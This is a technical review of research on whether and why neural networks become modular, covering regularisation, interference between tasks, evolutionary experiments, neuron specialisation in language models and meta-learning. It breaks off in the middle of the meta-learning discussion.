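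A connection cost can produce grouped wiring even when the task has no separate parts. Clune and colleagues also evolved networks to report whether any four pixels were lit, which requires information from every input. The cost raised Q on this task too, though less than on the task with two halves. A higher Q therefore does not show that the network has divided its task into useful parts.

Evolution can also add and remove whole connections, while gradient descent usually starts with every connection in place. According to *Seeing is Believing* (2023), an ordinary L1 penalty encourages only sparsity. Its method gives units positions in space, penalises long connections more heavily and periodically swaps units to shorten the wiring. Networks trained this way develop visible modules. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks, which feed their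 activity back into themselves. Ordinary training produced groups of units that specialised in the same subtask, but these units had no strong connections to one another. With the length penalty, units with similar functions also became neighbours and connected to one another.

### Why studies disagree about L1, L2 and dropout

Whether a penalty increases modularity depends heavily on the measure. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, varying the strength of L1, L2 and dropout. L2 increased modularity, L1 had a weak effect, and dropout increased modularity the most. They had expected L2 to have little effect, because of the rotation argument above, L1 to increase modularity, and dropout to reduce it.

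Lange and colleagues calculated Q from how similarly pairs of units behaved, not from their wiring. Dropout raised Q mainly by making units within each group near-copies of one another, so if one unit drops out, another can supply the same information. These copies increase Q but don't show that the groups perform different subtasks. The result is compatible with the separate channels in the four-function network, since each channel could contain redundant units, but it is weak evidence for such channels in a digit classifier.

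Despite the rotation argument, L2 could favour separation on some tasks. The penalty itself does not distinguish separated weights from rotated ones, but in a ReLU layer the rotated weights usually compute a different function, and restoring the original function may require larger weights.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used two scores to measure how separate groups of units are in a network. The absolute score was better when less of the groups' connection strength led outside them. The relative score compared this result with 50 copies of the network whose weights had been shuffled within each layer, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. In unpruned, fully connected networks, L1 and L2 penalties improved the absolute score but worsened the relative one, while dropout improved both.

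The two scores can move in opposite directions because a few strong weights among many weak ones are easy to divide into groups, even if their arrangement is random. A penalty can create this mix without arranging the strong weights any better. The architecture also matters, as L2 improved both scores in small convolutional networks before weak weights were removed.

| Study | What it measured | L1 | L2 | Dropout |
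|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Separate channels for four known functions | Sparse wiring, no clear channels | No separation | Separate channels |
| Shi and colleagues | Specialization of weights for five calculations | Large increase in later layers | Smaller effect than L1 | Not tested |
| Lange and colleagues | Groups of units that behave alike | Weak increase | Modest increase | Largest increase |
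| Filan and colleagues, fully connected networks with all weights | Grouped wiring: absolute score / relative score | Better / worse | Better / worse | Better / better |

Lange and colleagues grouped the same units by the inputs that drive them and, separately, by their effects on the output. The two groupings had little in common, so an engineer who used the input-based grouping to edit one part of a network could change several outputs at once.

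## Interference between tasks trained together

Developers can add penalties or noise to encourage modularity, but the training data could also create pressure towards it if one network has to learn several tasks. Tasks that use the same units can interfere with one another, and giving each task its own units would prevent this. Interference raises the training loss or slows its fall, so training can favour modules whether or not they help out-of-distribution. But tasks can also help one another by sharing units, so training on many tasks favours separation only for some combinations.

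### Collisions in processing and in learning

Han and colleagues point out that interference can arise while a network processes an input or while it learns. Interference in processing occurs when a network needs two pieces of information at once but represents them in a way that later layers can't separate. For example, if a single unit carries p + q, later layers can't recover either number. Two units are enough to make both recoverable, whether they carry p and q separately or carry p + q and p − q, as in the mixed solution to the four-function task. Avoiding this kind of interference therefore requires separate directions in the network's activity, but those directions can involve all the same units. If the network doesn't need both numbers at once, one unit can carry p for some inputs and q for others, as long as later layers can distinguish the two cases.

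Interference in learning occurs when a training step for one task changes weights that another task uses. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B, and η is the learning rate, a small step for task A changes the loss on task B by about

−η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and improving A makes B worse.

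Suppose two tasks share two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and task A's gradient is (2, 1). Each step in the table below sums the two tasks' gradients. In the last column, each task has its own copy of the two weights.

| Gradients | B's gradient | Dot product | Effect of A's part of the step on B's loss | Fall in each loss, shared weights | Fall in each loss, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
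| Conflicting | (−2, 1) | −3 | Rises by 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | (1, −2) | 0 | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aligned | (2, 1) | 5 | Falls by 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Separate copies more than double the rate of progress when the gradients conflict, but halve it when the gradients are aligned. The copies also use twice as many weights. The review *Cognitive Control* describes a similar trade-off in people, whose task-specific representations are less open to interference but harder to use when generalizing to new tasks.

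Conflict can also affect where training ends. Suppose tasks A and B share a weight w, and their losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², so A is solved at w = 1 and B at w = −1. Their total loss is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. The gradients there are −2 and 2, so they cancel and training stops with neither task solved. A network with a separate weight for each task, and a signal that identifies the current task, can bring both losses to zero, so the training loss directly favors separation in this case.

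A larger network may be able to solve both tasks with shared weights, but conflict between the tasks could still favour separation during training. When the two tasks' gradients on a shared weight point in opposite directions, they cancel and the weight hardly moves, while a weight that affects only one task receives that task's full gradient. By the same reasoning as in *The Neural Race Reduction*, separate pathways could then reduce the error first, whereas the shared pathway has the advantage when the tasks agree.

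Some methods act on gradient conflict explicitly. PCGrad removes the conflicting part of a gradient before each step. In the first row of the table, it would change A's gradient from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6), making its dot product with B's gradient zero. This protects B without changing the network's layout. *Mixture-of-Experts with Gradient Conflict-Driven Subspace Topology Pruning for Emergent Modularity* (Gan and Lei, 2025) uses conflict to decide which connections to cut. Its method computes the cosine similarity of two modules' gradients on the weights they share. When the similarity is negative, a penalty that ordinary training lacks weakens the modules' connections to those weights.

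### Do minibatches favour agreement?

Training in minibatches does, however, have an implicit preference that involves agreement between gradients. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared ordinary minibatch training with an ideal version that takes infinitely small steps. A step of ordinary size follows the slope at its starting point even though the slope changes along the way, so it drifts from the ideal path. They proved that, for small learning rates and on average over the possible orders of the minibatches, the drift has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

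modified loss = L + (η/4) |ḡ|² + (η/4) × average of |gₖ − ḡ|²

Here L is the ordinary training loss, ḡ is its gradient over the whole dataset, and gₖ is the gradient from minibatch k. The first penalty is on the size of ḡ, and the second is on differences between the minibatch gradients.

Suppose there are two minibatches, one for each task in the table. With conflicting gradients, the average gradient is (0, 1), so its squared size is 1 and the disagreement is 4. With unrelated gradients, both are 2.5. With aligned gradients, they are 5 and 0. Two modules with no weights in common always have unrelated gradients. The disagreement penalty therefore favours separate modules over shared weights when the tasks' gradients conflict, but favours sharing when their gradients can align.

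But the two penalties add up to 5 in all three cases. Their sum depends only on the sizes of the minibatch gradients, not on the angle between them, so it doesn't generally favor either arrangement. The sum does discourage compromises like w = 0, where the overall gradient is zero but each task still has a large gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty there is 0.1. Separate weights would remove it, but they would also lower the average loss from 1 to 0, a benefit ten times larger.

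The penalty also doesn't favor modular networks over mixed ones when both fit every example exactly, because all their minibatch gradients are zero. Smith and colleagues note that the ordinary and modified losses then have the same global minima. The penalty could still influence which minimum training reaches.

Minibatches normally contain a mixture of tasks, which weakens the effect further. The expected disagreement penalty is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the number of examples in a minibatch. Increasing the minibatch from 32 to 1,024 examples at the same learning rate makes the penalty about 32 times smaller, if the dataset is much larger than either minibatch.

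Smith and colleagues tested the theory by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate too small to produce much of the implicit penalty. Adding the penalty explicitly improved test accuracy. The best strength for the explicit penalty was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate without it, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, they weakened the implicit penalty by taking 16 small steps on each minibatch instead of one larger step. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. So the penalty seems to matter for in-distribution generalization, but they did not measure modularity. Their proof assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of minibatches in one pass through the data is small, which they call an extreme approximation.

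### Many tasks in small recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have studied multitask training mostly in small recurrent networks. In 2019, a group trained a single network on 20 related tasks, most of them common in animal experiments on memory and decision-making. According to Han and colleagues, some sets of units became active in only one task.

In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) used the same 20 tasks to test whether networks trained on more tasks develop more modular wiring. They varied the number of tasks and recurrent units, and calculated Q from the absolute values of the weights. In networks with 64 or 32 units, Q had no apparent relationship with the number of tasks. In networks with 25 or 16 units, which struggled to learn all the tasks, Q rose with the number of tasks. Each setting had only five runs, but the pattern is consistent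 with interference having a lasting effect mainly when a network has too few units to avoid it.

*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* supports this. Its recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks than when they learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Adding the tasks one after another increased modularity further, but it also changed the goal over time.

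Other multitask networks share representations between some tasks and separate others. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks that had each learned five kinds of choice. The activity for four similar tasks lay in largely the same directions. The fifth task presented its options in sequence and required working memory, and its activity lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those of the other four. One would expect this pattern from the gradient table, although the study measured activity rather than gradients.

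The units may also divide by type of calculation instead of by task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, tasks that required remembering a direction stored it using the same pattern of activity. When the units' activity could not be negative, clusters of units produced these reusable patterns, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that needed its pattern. Such a network is functionally modular, but it doesn't have one module for each task.

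Networks trained on independent tasks don't always develop separate units for each. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* trained recurrent networks to remember two independent signals. The units continued to respond to a mixture of both unless the training objective also penalised information shared between two groups of units. A network can keep two signals p and q distinguishable without giving them separate units, for example by encoding them as p + q and p − q.

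### When the right answer depends on context

Conflict is easiest to see when the same input requires different answers in different contexts. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who might want ripe fruit to eat today but unripe fruit to eat later in the week. No weighted sum of ripeness and date gives the right answer for all four combinations, so the network's hidden layer has to combine them nonlinearly.

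One solution is to divide the hidden units by date. Some are active only when the fruit is for today and learn to accept ripe fruit, while others are active only when it is for later and learn to accept unripe fruit. Training on one date then doesn't change the other date's units, because inactive units don't contribute to the output. But the network could equally well divide its units by ripeness, with one group accepting ripe fruit if it is for today and the other accepting unripe fruit if it is for later.

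A second task can rule out this alternative. Suppose the network also has to report whether the fruit is the right size, which is large for today and small for later. Dividing the units by date works for both tasks, but dividing them by ripeness doesn't help with the second, because each group would still have to combine size and date. Johnston and Fusi show that as tasks are added, the number of alternative divisions that work for all of them falls rapidly, while the division by context always works.

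They tested these ideas in networks with one hidden layer. Each input had three features relevant to the decision, two signals for the context and four irrelevant features, and the networks learned between 1 and 20 tasks. They also varied how the inputs encoded this information. In the low-dimensional version, each feature had its own direction in the input, while in the high-dimensional version, each direction represented a particular combination of all the features.

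Separate groups of units specialised in the two contexts when the inputs were low-dimensional, even if the network had only one task. No such groups appeared with high-dimensional inputs, even with ten tasks. Those inputs already contain the necessary combinations, so the network doesn't need to divide the problem. With enough tasks, these networks did use different directions of activity for the two contexts, but in the same units. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) keeps the requirement of low-dimensional input and extends the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally.

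Speed of learning seems to explain the difference. For inputs between the two extremes, Johnston and Fusi trained separate networks on the low-dimensional part and on the part made of combinations. They expected specialised units wherever the low-dimensional part allowed faster learning. This is another version of the race between pathways, and here training can favour separation because the two contexts require different rules.

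In these experiments, the networks performed better on inputs they had never encountered when the inputs were low-dimensional, but the number of training tasks had little effect on this kind of OOD generalization. Modular networks learned new contexts faster than unstructured networks when those contexts resembled the old ones, but more slowly when they were unrelated.

The starting point of training may also matter. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) compares "lazy" learning, in which the hidden layer remains a random expansion of the inputs, with "rich" learning, in which hidden units come to respond more strongly to the relevant features. Only rich learning represents potentially conflicting tasks along perpendicular directions, and it is slower but more robust than lazy learning.

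When several tasks use the same features in the same way, multitask training can favour a shared representation instead. Johnston and Fusi, in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that multitask training produces representations that follow the underlying features and support generalization. For example, the gradients for such tasks can push the network toward the same representation of ripeness, even if each task uses ripeness for a different decision.

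### Separable inputs and limited resources

Béna and Goodman's experiments with two-part digit networks showed that modular wiring doesn't guarantee specialisation. The experiments also provide evidence about what encourages it, because they varied both the capacity of a network and the similarity of its subtasks.

Specialisation depended mainly on the number of cross-connections when each half received only its own digit, and mainly on the number of units in each half when both halves received both digits. With shared inputs, specialisation appeared when a half became too small to recognise both digits by itself, but it was much weaker than with separate inputs. This agrees with Wu and Gu's finding that the number of tasks mattered only in small networks.

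Specialisation also required training data that made the subtasks separable. When the two digits were often the same, the halves did not specialise, because knowing one digit gave most of the information about the other. They specialised more when they had to recognise letters from two different sets, which made what one half learned less useful to the other. Both results fit the idea that training favours separation when sharing helps little. But Béna and Goodman changed the wiring and the data by hand and did not measure gradient conflict, so limited capacity could have caused specialisation without such conflict.

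### Four kinds of task in six language models

Large language models have far more capacity than these networks, and they learn from text on a huge variety of subjects. Han and colleagues examined whether they use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For many of the tasks, no one has directly checked which brain network people use, so the researchers assigned domains partly by analogy.

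The study tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters each. Each test problem had an altered version with a different answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" became "130 − 129 =", and a hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath became a heavy iron chain dropped into a swimming pool. The analysis included only pairs in which the model got both versions right.

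To find the neurons that mattered for a task, Han and colleagues gave every neuron in the models' feed-forward layers a score:

(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one changes with the neuron's activity. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the versions and affects the answer. The score is a linear estimate of how much the preference would change if the neuron's activity on one version replaced its activity on the other. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

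The overlap between two tasks is the number of top neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Since the sets are equal in size, two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. The overlap was higher within domains in all six models.

They then tested whether the neurons affected behaviour. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on the other. While the model worked on the original problem, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on the altered version. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were from different domains.

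| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss of accuracy within domain (points) | Loss of accuracy in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The 25.9-point average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. If each domain counts equally, the average loss is about 19 points. The result for social reasoning was in the same direction as the others but was not statistically significant.

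Replacing neurons' activity disrupts a model more than switching the neurons off, because it feeds the model misleading information. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the activity of formal reasoning neurons lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, while setting it to zero lowered them by 6.2. Scores in other domains still fell much less, by 0.7 points. The neurons are therefore selective, but the models can often perform well without them.

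Much of the network's computation is also less specialised than the top 0.1% of neurons. When Han and colleagues included the top 5%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. This gap would inevitably narrow somewhat as the sets grow. But replacing the activity of the top 5% in the Qwen model also lowered performance by 16.6 points across domains, compared with 43.0 within them. Even at 0.1%, tasks from different domains share 6% of their top neurons, about 60 times what two random sets would share, though some neurons may simply have a large influence on all outputs. The models seem to have specialised neurons but also to share a good deal of computation across tasks, and whether this makes them decomposable is a separate question.

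### Similar words or similar reasoning

Tasks in one domain use similar words, so the neurons might have responded to vocabulary instead of the kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks automatically, by shared neurons and, separately, by the similarity of their prompts. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of similarity in wording or meaning scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than similarity in meaning could explain.

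GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, provided another check. It did well on the language tasks but failed the reasoning tasks, usually because it gave the same answer to both versions of a problem. Its neurons showed the division between language and everything else, but not the finer division between formal, physical and social reasoning. If the problems' wording alone had produced that finer division, it should have appeared in GPT-2 too.

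This control helps show that the division depends on more than the test materials, but it provides little evidence about the cause, because GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and learned from different data. GPT-2 also fails at the task, so it may have no neurons that carry out the reasoning for the method to find.

### Is interference the cause?

Han and colleagues propose that the models became modular to avoid interference. Predicting a word near the end of a detective novel might require deduction, an understanding of motives and knowledge of how bullets travel, all at once. Separate neurons would keep these computations from interfering with each other and let the model learn about one subject without damaging what it knows about another. The brain might have specialised partly to save energy, but a language model's loss does not penalise the number of active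 neurons, so the researchers suggest that interference alone may be enough to produce modularity.

However, the study did not manipulate interference or measure gradient conflict during training. Ruling out a need to save energy leaves several other explanations. Arithmetic and grammar may use different neurons because they require different calculations, even if sharing neurons would do no harm. Penalties on the weights could also contribute. The resemblance to the brain would be stronger evidence if the two systems were unrelated, but language models learn from text that people wrote.

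A better test would be to train models from scratch and vary the interference between domains while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For interference in processing, one group of models could train on passages that require two domains at the same time, such as arithmetic and social reasoning. Another group could train on the same amount of each in separate passages. If interference in processing causes specialisation, the first group should develop less overlap between the neurons for the two domains than the second.

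To test interference in learning, researchers could use a method like PCGrad to remove the conflicting part of each domain's gradient before every step. In a comparison group, they would remove an equally large part of the gradient in a random direction. If conflict causes specialisation, removing it should leave the domains sharing more neurons than in the comparison group. Repeating both experiments with wider and narrower networks would show whether the effect depends on limited capacity, as results from the small recurrent networks suggest. If the domains separated just as much in every condition, that would favour the simpler explanation that different tasks need different calculations.

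## Training and selection that include distribution shift

None of the influences discussed so far rewards a network for coping with distribution shift. The process that produces the network can reward this if it includes shifts. A developer can put shifts into the training data, score networks by how quickly they adapt after a shift, or train many networks and keep the one that does best on unfamiliar cases. Evolution may do something similar, and the best-known experiments on modularity under changing goals came from evolutionary biology.

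### Whether adaptability can evolve

Biologists call a system evolvable if random variations sometimes improve it. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, expected modular organisms to be more evolvable. By "modular" they meant that most genes affect only traits that serve a single function, so a mutation that improves the legs rarely harms the eyes. They reviewed several models of how modularity might have originated, but thought biologists knew too little to judge them.

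Natural selection, like gradient training, acts on current performance, so an advantage that appears only after some future change cannot explain why organisms are modular. Draghi and Wagner (2008) reply that selection accumulates information about the past, which can look like anticipation. If droughts keep returning, the surviving lineages may be those that adapt quickly to drought, and they will be ready for the next one. In their view, the objection raises an empirical question about how well past environments predict future ones, not a logical paradox.

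Another objection, from the geneticist Michael Lynch, is that populations evolve, not individuals, so selection for evolvability seems to require competition between whole populations, which many biologists consider a weak force. Draghi and Wagner answer that a 1981 model had already shown that this reasoning is faulty. A gene variant that makes useful mutations more likely can spread within a single population, because offspring that inherit a useful mutation often also inherit the variant that helped produce it.

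*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports direct evidence from bacteria. Lineages had to switch back and forth, by mutation, between a type that overproduces cellulose and one that does not. A lineage that failed to produce the required type in time went extinct, and a copy of a surviving lineage took its place. The experiment began with four groups of eight lineages. In two of the groups, the winning lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, which raised their mutation rate across the genome at least 300-fold. A third group died out at the 48th switch.

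In the remaining group, a short DNA sequence in one regulatory gene became repeated several times. Cells often gain or lose such repeats when they copy their DNA, and each gain or loss could turn the gene on or off, changing the cell's type. The mutation rate at this one site eventually rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate elsewhere did not change. Once lineages began to switch in this way, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

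So selection can produce evolvability, but Lynch's objection still partly holds. Barnett and colleagues calculate that all four groups would have died out early if the experiment had not let surviving lineages replace extinct ones. Competition between lineages, which the researchers had arranged, was therefore essential. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013) adds that evolvability can increase without any selection for it. In its simulations, random drift was enough to make evolvable organisms look more common, because their descendants spread over a wider range of forms.

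The mutation-prone site also shows that evolvability and modularity are different, because it helps bacteria make one particular switch without dividing them into parts that work independently. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, argues that the advantages usually credited to modularity depend on a match between the ways an organism readily varies and the changes selection favours. A modular organism may achieve this match more easily, but modules that divide its traits in the wrong way will not help it.

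### Goals that share subtasks

Kashtan and Alon (2005) tested whether changing goals could produce modularity in simulated evolution. One of their experiments evolved circuits of simple logic gates. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, later used the same approach to study how such circuits adapt. Their circuits had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and a typical goal was

(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

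Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular, even though the goal divides neatly into three operations. In the other condition, the goal changed every 20 generations, and the circuits developed a separate module for each operation. For example, one XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, might become EQ, which is true when its two inputs are the same, and then change back.

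Circuits evolved under changing goals usually needed only one or two mutations to adapt to a goal they had evolved under before, and often adapted within a single generation. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a similar change. A mutation inside one module also had less effect on the other modules in circuits evolved under changing goals, with a median effect of 0.01 compared with 0.04 under a fixed goal.

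These results concern goals that the circuits had already encountered. To test new goals, Parter and colleagues put equal numbers of circuits from the two conditions into one population and let them compete. Descendants of the circuits that had evolved under changing goals took over in about 75% of runs when the new goal combined familiar operations in an unfamiliar way, and in about 70% when it contained an operation that had never appeared before. Neither kind of circuit had an advantage on randomly chosen goals, which did not divide into the same parts.

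Selection had therefore produced circuits that did well on new goals, but only if those goals had a familiar structure. These circuits typically used more gates than the best circuits for any one goal, and when the goal stopped changing, even a slight pressure for smaller circuits eroded their adaptability within a few tens of generations.

In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) showed that these effects don't depend on the details of logic circuits. They mathematically solved a simple model of evolution under such goals, and used it to explain how modular structure can emerge quickly and why evolution can be faster when the goal changes than when it stays fixed.

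### Remembering the past without generalizing

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, treat past environments as training data and future ones as test data. They simulated gene networks that control an organism's development. The organisms resembled insects with four features, such as antennae and front wings, and each feature had two useful states. Selection switched between three targets from a set of eight insects that all used these features. The researchers then checked which insects the evolved networks tended to produce from random starting points.

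The result depended on how fast the target changed. When it changed every 2 generations, the networks produced a single compromise insect that matched none of the targets. When it changed every 4 million generations, they produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, they produced all three targets and, less often, three of the five insects they had never been selected to produce. No rate of change led them to produce all eight insects.

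Longer evolution did not solve this problem. The networks at first got better at producing both past and new insects, but then kept improving on the past ones while getting worse on the new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. Noise in the targets delayed it, and a penalty on strong connections stopped the decline. With a penalty that favoured fewer connections, which corresponds to L1, the networks did much better and produced all eight insects after selection on only three.

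Selection on past changes therefore rewards memorising those changes, which can take the place of generalising. In the most successful simulations, the targets supplied the shared features and the penalty kept the networks from memorising particular combinations.

### The replication that mostly failed

Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, on small neural networks, is closer to machine learning. The networks had to recognise patterns in the two halves of an eight-pixel image, a task that Clune and colleagues later adopted. The goal alternated between "a pattern on the left and one on the right" and "a pattern on the left or one on the right". The published network had one module for each half and a small final part that combined their answers, and only this final part had to change when the goal changed.

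McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery tried to replicate this experiment in 2022. Their networks were non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals, even when they varied the mutation rate, population size and selection method. They had simplified how the original experiment chose parents for each generation, so the replication was not exact, but they thought an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested should survive such small changes. They did not try to replicate the experiment with logic circuits.

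They had expected modular networks to win because they need less change. If a switch affects only one module, and that module holds a tenth of the weights, the search for a new solution has a tenth as many dimensions. But some non-modular network might need even less change for one particular switch. If selection repeats that switch thousands of times, it can find such a network and favor it for being tuned to that switch.

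In the task with two halves, for example, let L be 1 if the left half contains a pattern and 0 if not, and let R be the same for the right half. "Left and right" is true when L + R is more than 1.5, and "left or right" is true when it is more than 0.5. Any network that computes L + R can therefore switch goals by changing a single bias in its output unit. This is true even if the network computes the sum in a tangled way that never represents either half by itself, so alternating between these two goals doesn't put it at a disadvantage to a network with separate modules for L and R.

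Other simulations also suggest that a system can become good at switching without becoming modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes gene networks whose target kept alternating. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes had to alternate. An earlier model produced modularity by selecting for two partly overlapping targets at once, but the two models also differed in other ways, so the timing of the targets may not explain the different result.

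The 2022 project offered its explanation as a hypothesis. Another possibility is that the evolutionary search may have failed to find modular solutions, in which case the switches could not have favored them. Clune and colleagues' simulations with a connection cost produced modular networks on almost the same task, and those networks adapted faster to a change of goal. Modular solutions to this kind of task therefore exist and can help, but these simulations don't show which explanation is right for the failed replication.

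The project team also had trouble defining which changes of goal should count as modular. They proposed that a change is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, whose weights differ only within a single module. A reader pointed out that large networks often need only about 10% of their weights for a task. One could then confine all the necessary changes to that 10%, so almost any two goals would qualify. In reply, the team acknowledged the problem but did not settle on a solution.

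### Goals that never repeat

The project's remedy was to draw each new goal at random from a large set and never repeat one. All the goals would share the same subtasks, so a network could no longer prepare for the next goal by being tuned to one particular switch between goals, and would have to learn what the goals had in common.

One proposed test trains a network with gradient descent. The network receives two handwritten digits side by side, with values x and y, and has to output ax + by. The numbers a and b change from time to time, and the network doesn't receive them as inputs, so it can detect a change only through its errors.

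A reader of the proposal ran a small version of this test with MNIST digits. Some networks always had to output x + y. The others had to output ax + by, with a and b drawn at random every 10 epochs from the non-zero whole numbers between −8 and 8. Training lasted 100 epochs, and both groups had the goal x + y for the last 10. With 256 possible goals and only nine random draws, few goals would have repeated.

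To measure modularity, the reader changed one digit, kept the other fixed, and recorded how much the network's activity changed. If v and u are the lists of activity before and after, the measure is

|v − u| / √(|v||u|)

In a network with a separate module for each digit, changing one digit should leave much of the activity unchanged, so a lower value suggests more modularity. The average was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, a fall of about 19%. There were about four runs of each kind, and one or two further runs with varying goals failed to learn anything.

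The difference looks larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02 for the fixed goal and 0.05 for varying goals. But the reader was not satisfied with the measure, and there is good reason to doubt it. If many units have a large activity that hardly depends on the image, the value will be low even if every unit responds slightly to both digits. Varying goals might have produced such activity. The test suggests that varying goals change a network's internal activity, but it is only weak evidence that they make the network modular.

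There is also a problem with the choice of goals. Suppose that the last hidden layer contains two units. They could carry x and y, or they could carry x + y and x − y. The second pair is just as useful, since

ax + by = ½(a + b)(x + y) + ½(a − b)(x − y)

In both cases, the network can meet every goal of this form by changing two output weights, so never repeating a goal is not enough to rule out a mixed solution.

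### Why gradient descent may respond differently

Separate units might still have an advantage if goals changed one part at a time. Suppose a goes from 1 to 2 while b stays at 1. Adapting a network with separate units means changing one output weight, from 1 to 2, while adapting the mixed network means changing two, from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). The difference matters for evolution if mutations usually change one weight at a time, because the mixed network then needs two mutations that work together.

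Plain gradient descent changes both weights in the same step. If the mixed units are scaled to the same overall size as the separate ones, and only the output weights are trained, the two networks give identical outputs after every step, so neither adapts faster, whatever the goal. This result covers only a linear output layer, and the advantage could return with nonlinear units, an L1 penalty or a training method that adjusts each weight's step size separately. But it is a reason not to assume that results from simulated evolution also apply to gradient training.

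Gradient descent also lacks the competition that drove the experiments with bacteria and circuits. In an evolving population, lineages that adapt slowly after a switch leave fewer descendants. An ordinary training run has only one network. Slow adaptation raises the average loss over the run, but no step compares the network with one that would have adapted faster.

Alternation can nevertheless bring gradient descent to a separated solution when no other solution works in every phase. In the thermometer example, both thermometers first hang in the same room, and gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (½, ½), as before. In the second phase, someone unplugs the second thermometer, so it always reads 0. The loss is now (w₁ − 1)², and training moves the weights to (1, ½). When the thermometer is plugged in again, training moves them to (0.75, 0.25), and the next unplugged phase moves them to (1,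 0.25). The unwanted weight, w₂, halves in every cycle and is below 0.001 after ten.

The weights settle at (1, 0) because that is the only pair that fits both phases. No step in this process rewards adaptability, and training on a mixture of the two kinds of data would produce the same weights. Alternating phases is another way to include the informative cases that the original training data left out.

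In this example, training on one kind of failure also makes the model worse at coping with another kind that was not sampled. Suppose that, after training, the first thermometer breaks and always reads 0, while the second still gives the room's temperature. The separated model then has an average squared error of 1, which is no better than always answering 0, while the mixed model (½, ½) has an error of ¼.

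Recurrent networks provide some evidence from a richer setting. In one study, networks that learned tasks one after another became more modular than those that learned them together. However, these networks also had limited capacity, so interference between tasks may explain the result even if training did not reward adaptability. A network that receives a signal identifying the current goal does not need to adapt when the goal switches, because it can learn a separate response for each goal, as in ordinary training on several tasks.

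### Scoring the speed of adaptation

Meta-learning gives gradient descent a reward for adapting well to distribution shift, which ordinary training lacks. It uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, a model adapts to a new task or a shifted data source by ordinary training. The outer loop scores how well the model adapted and adjusts something that carries over to the next round, such as the starting weights or the model's structure. The shifted data are out of distribution for the inner loop's earlier training, but the outer loop uses them directly.

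Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, used the speed of adaptation to choose between two structures. Suppose that a model has to learn how the altitude and temperature of towns vary together, and that altitude affects temperature but not the reverse. It can represent the data in two ways:

- the probability of each altitude, and the probability of each temperature given the altitude
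- the probability of each temperature, and the probability of each altitude given the temperature

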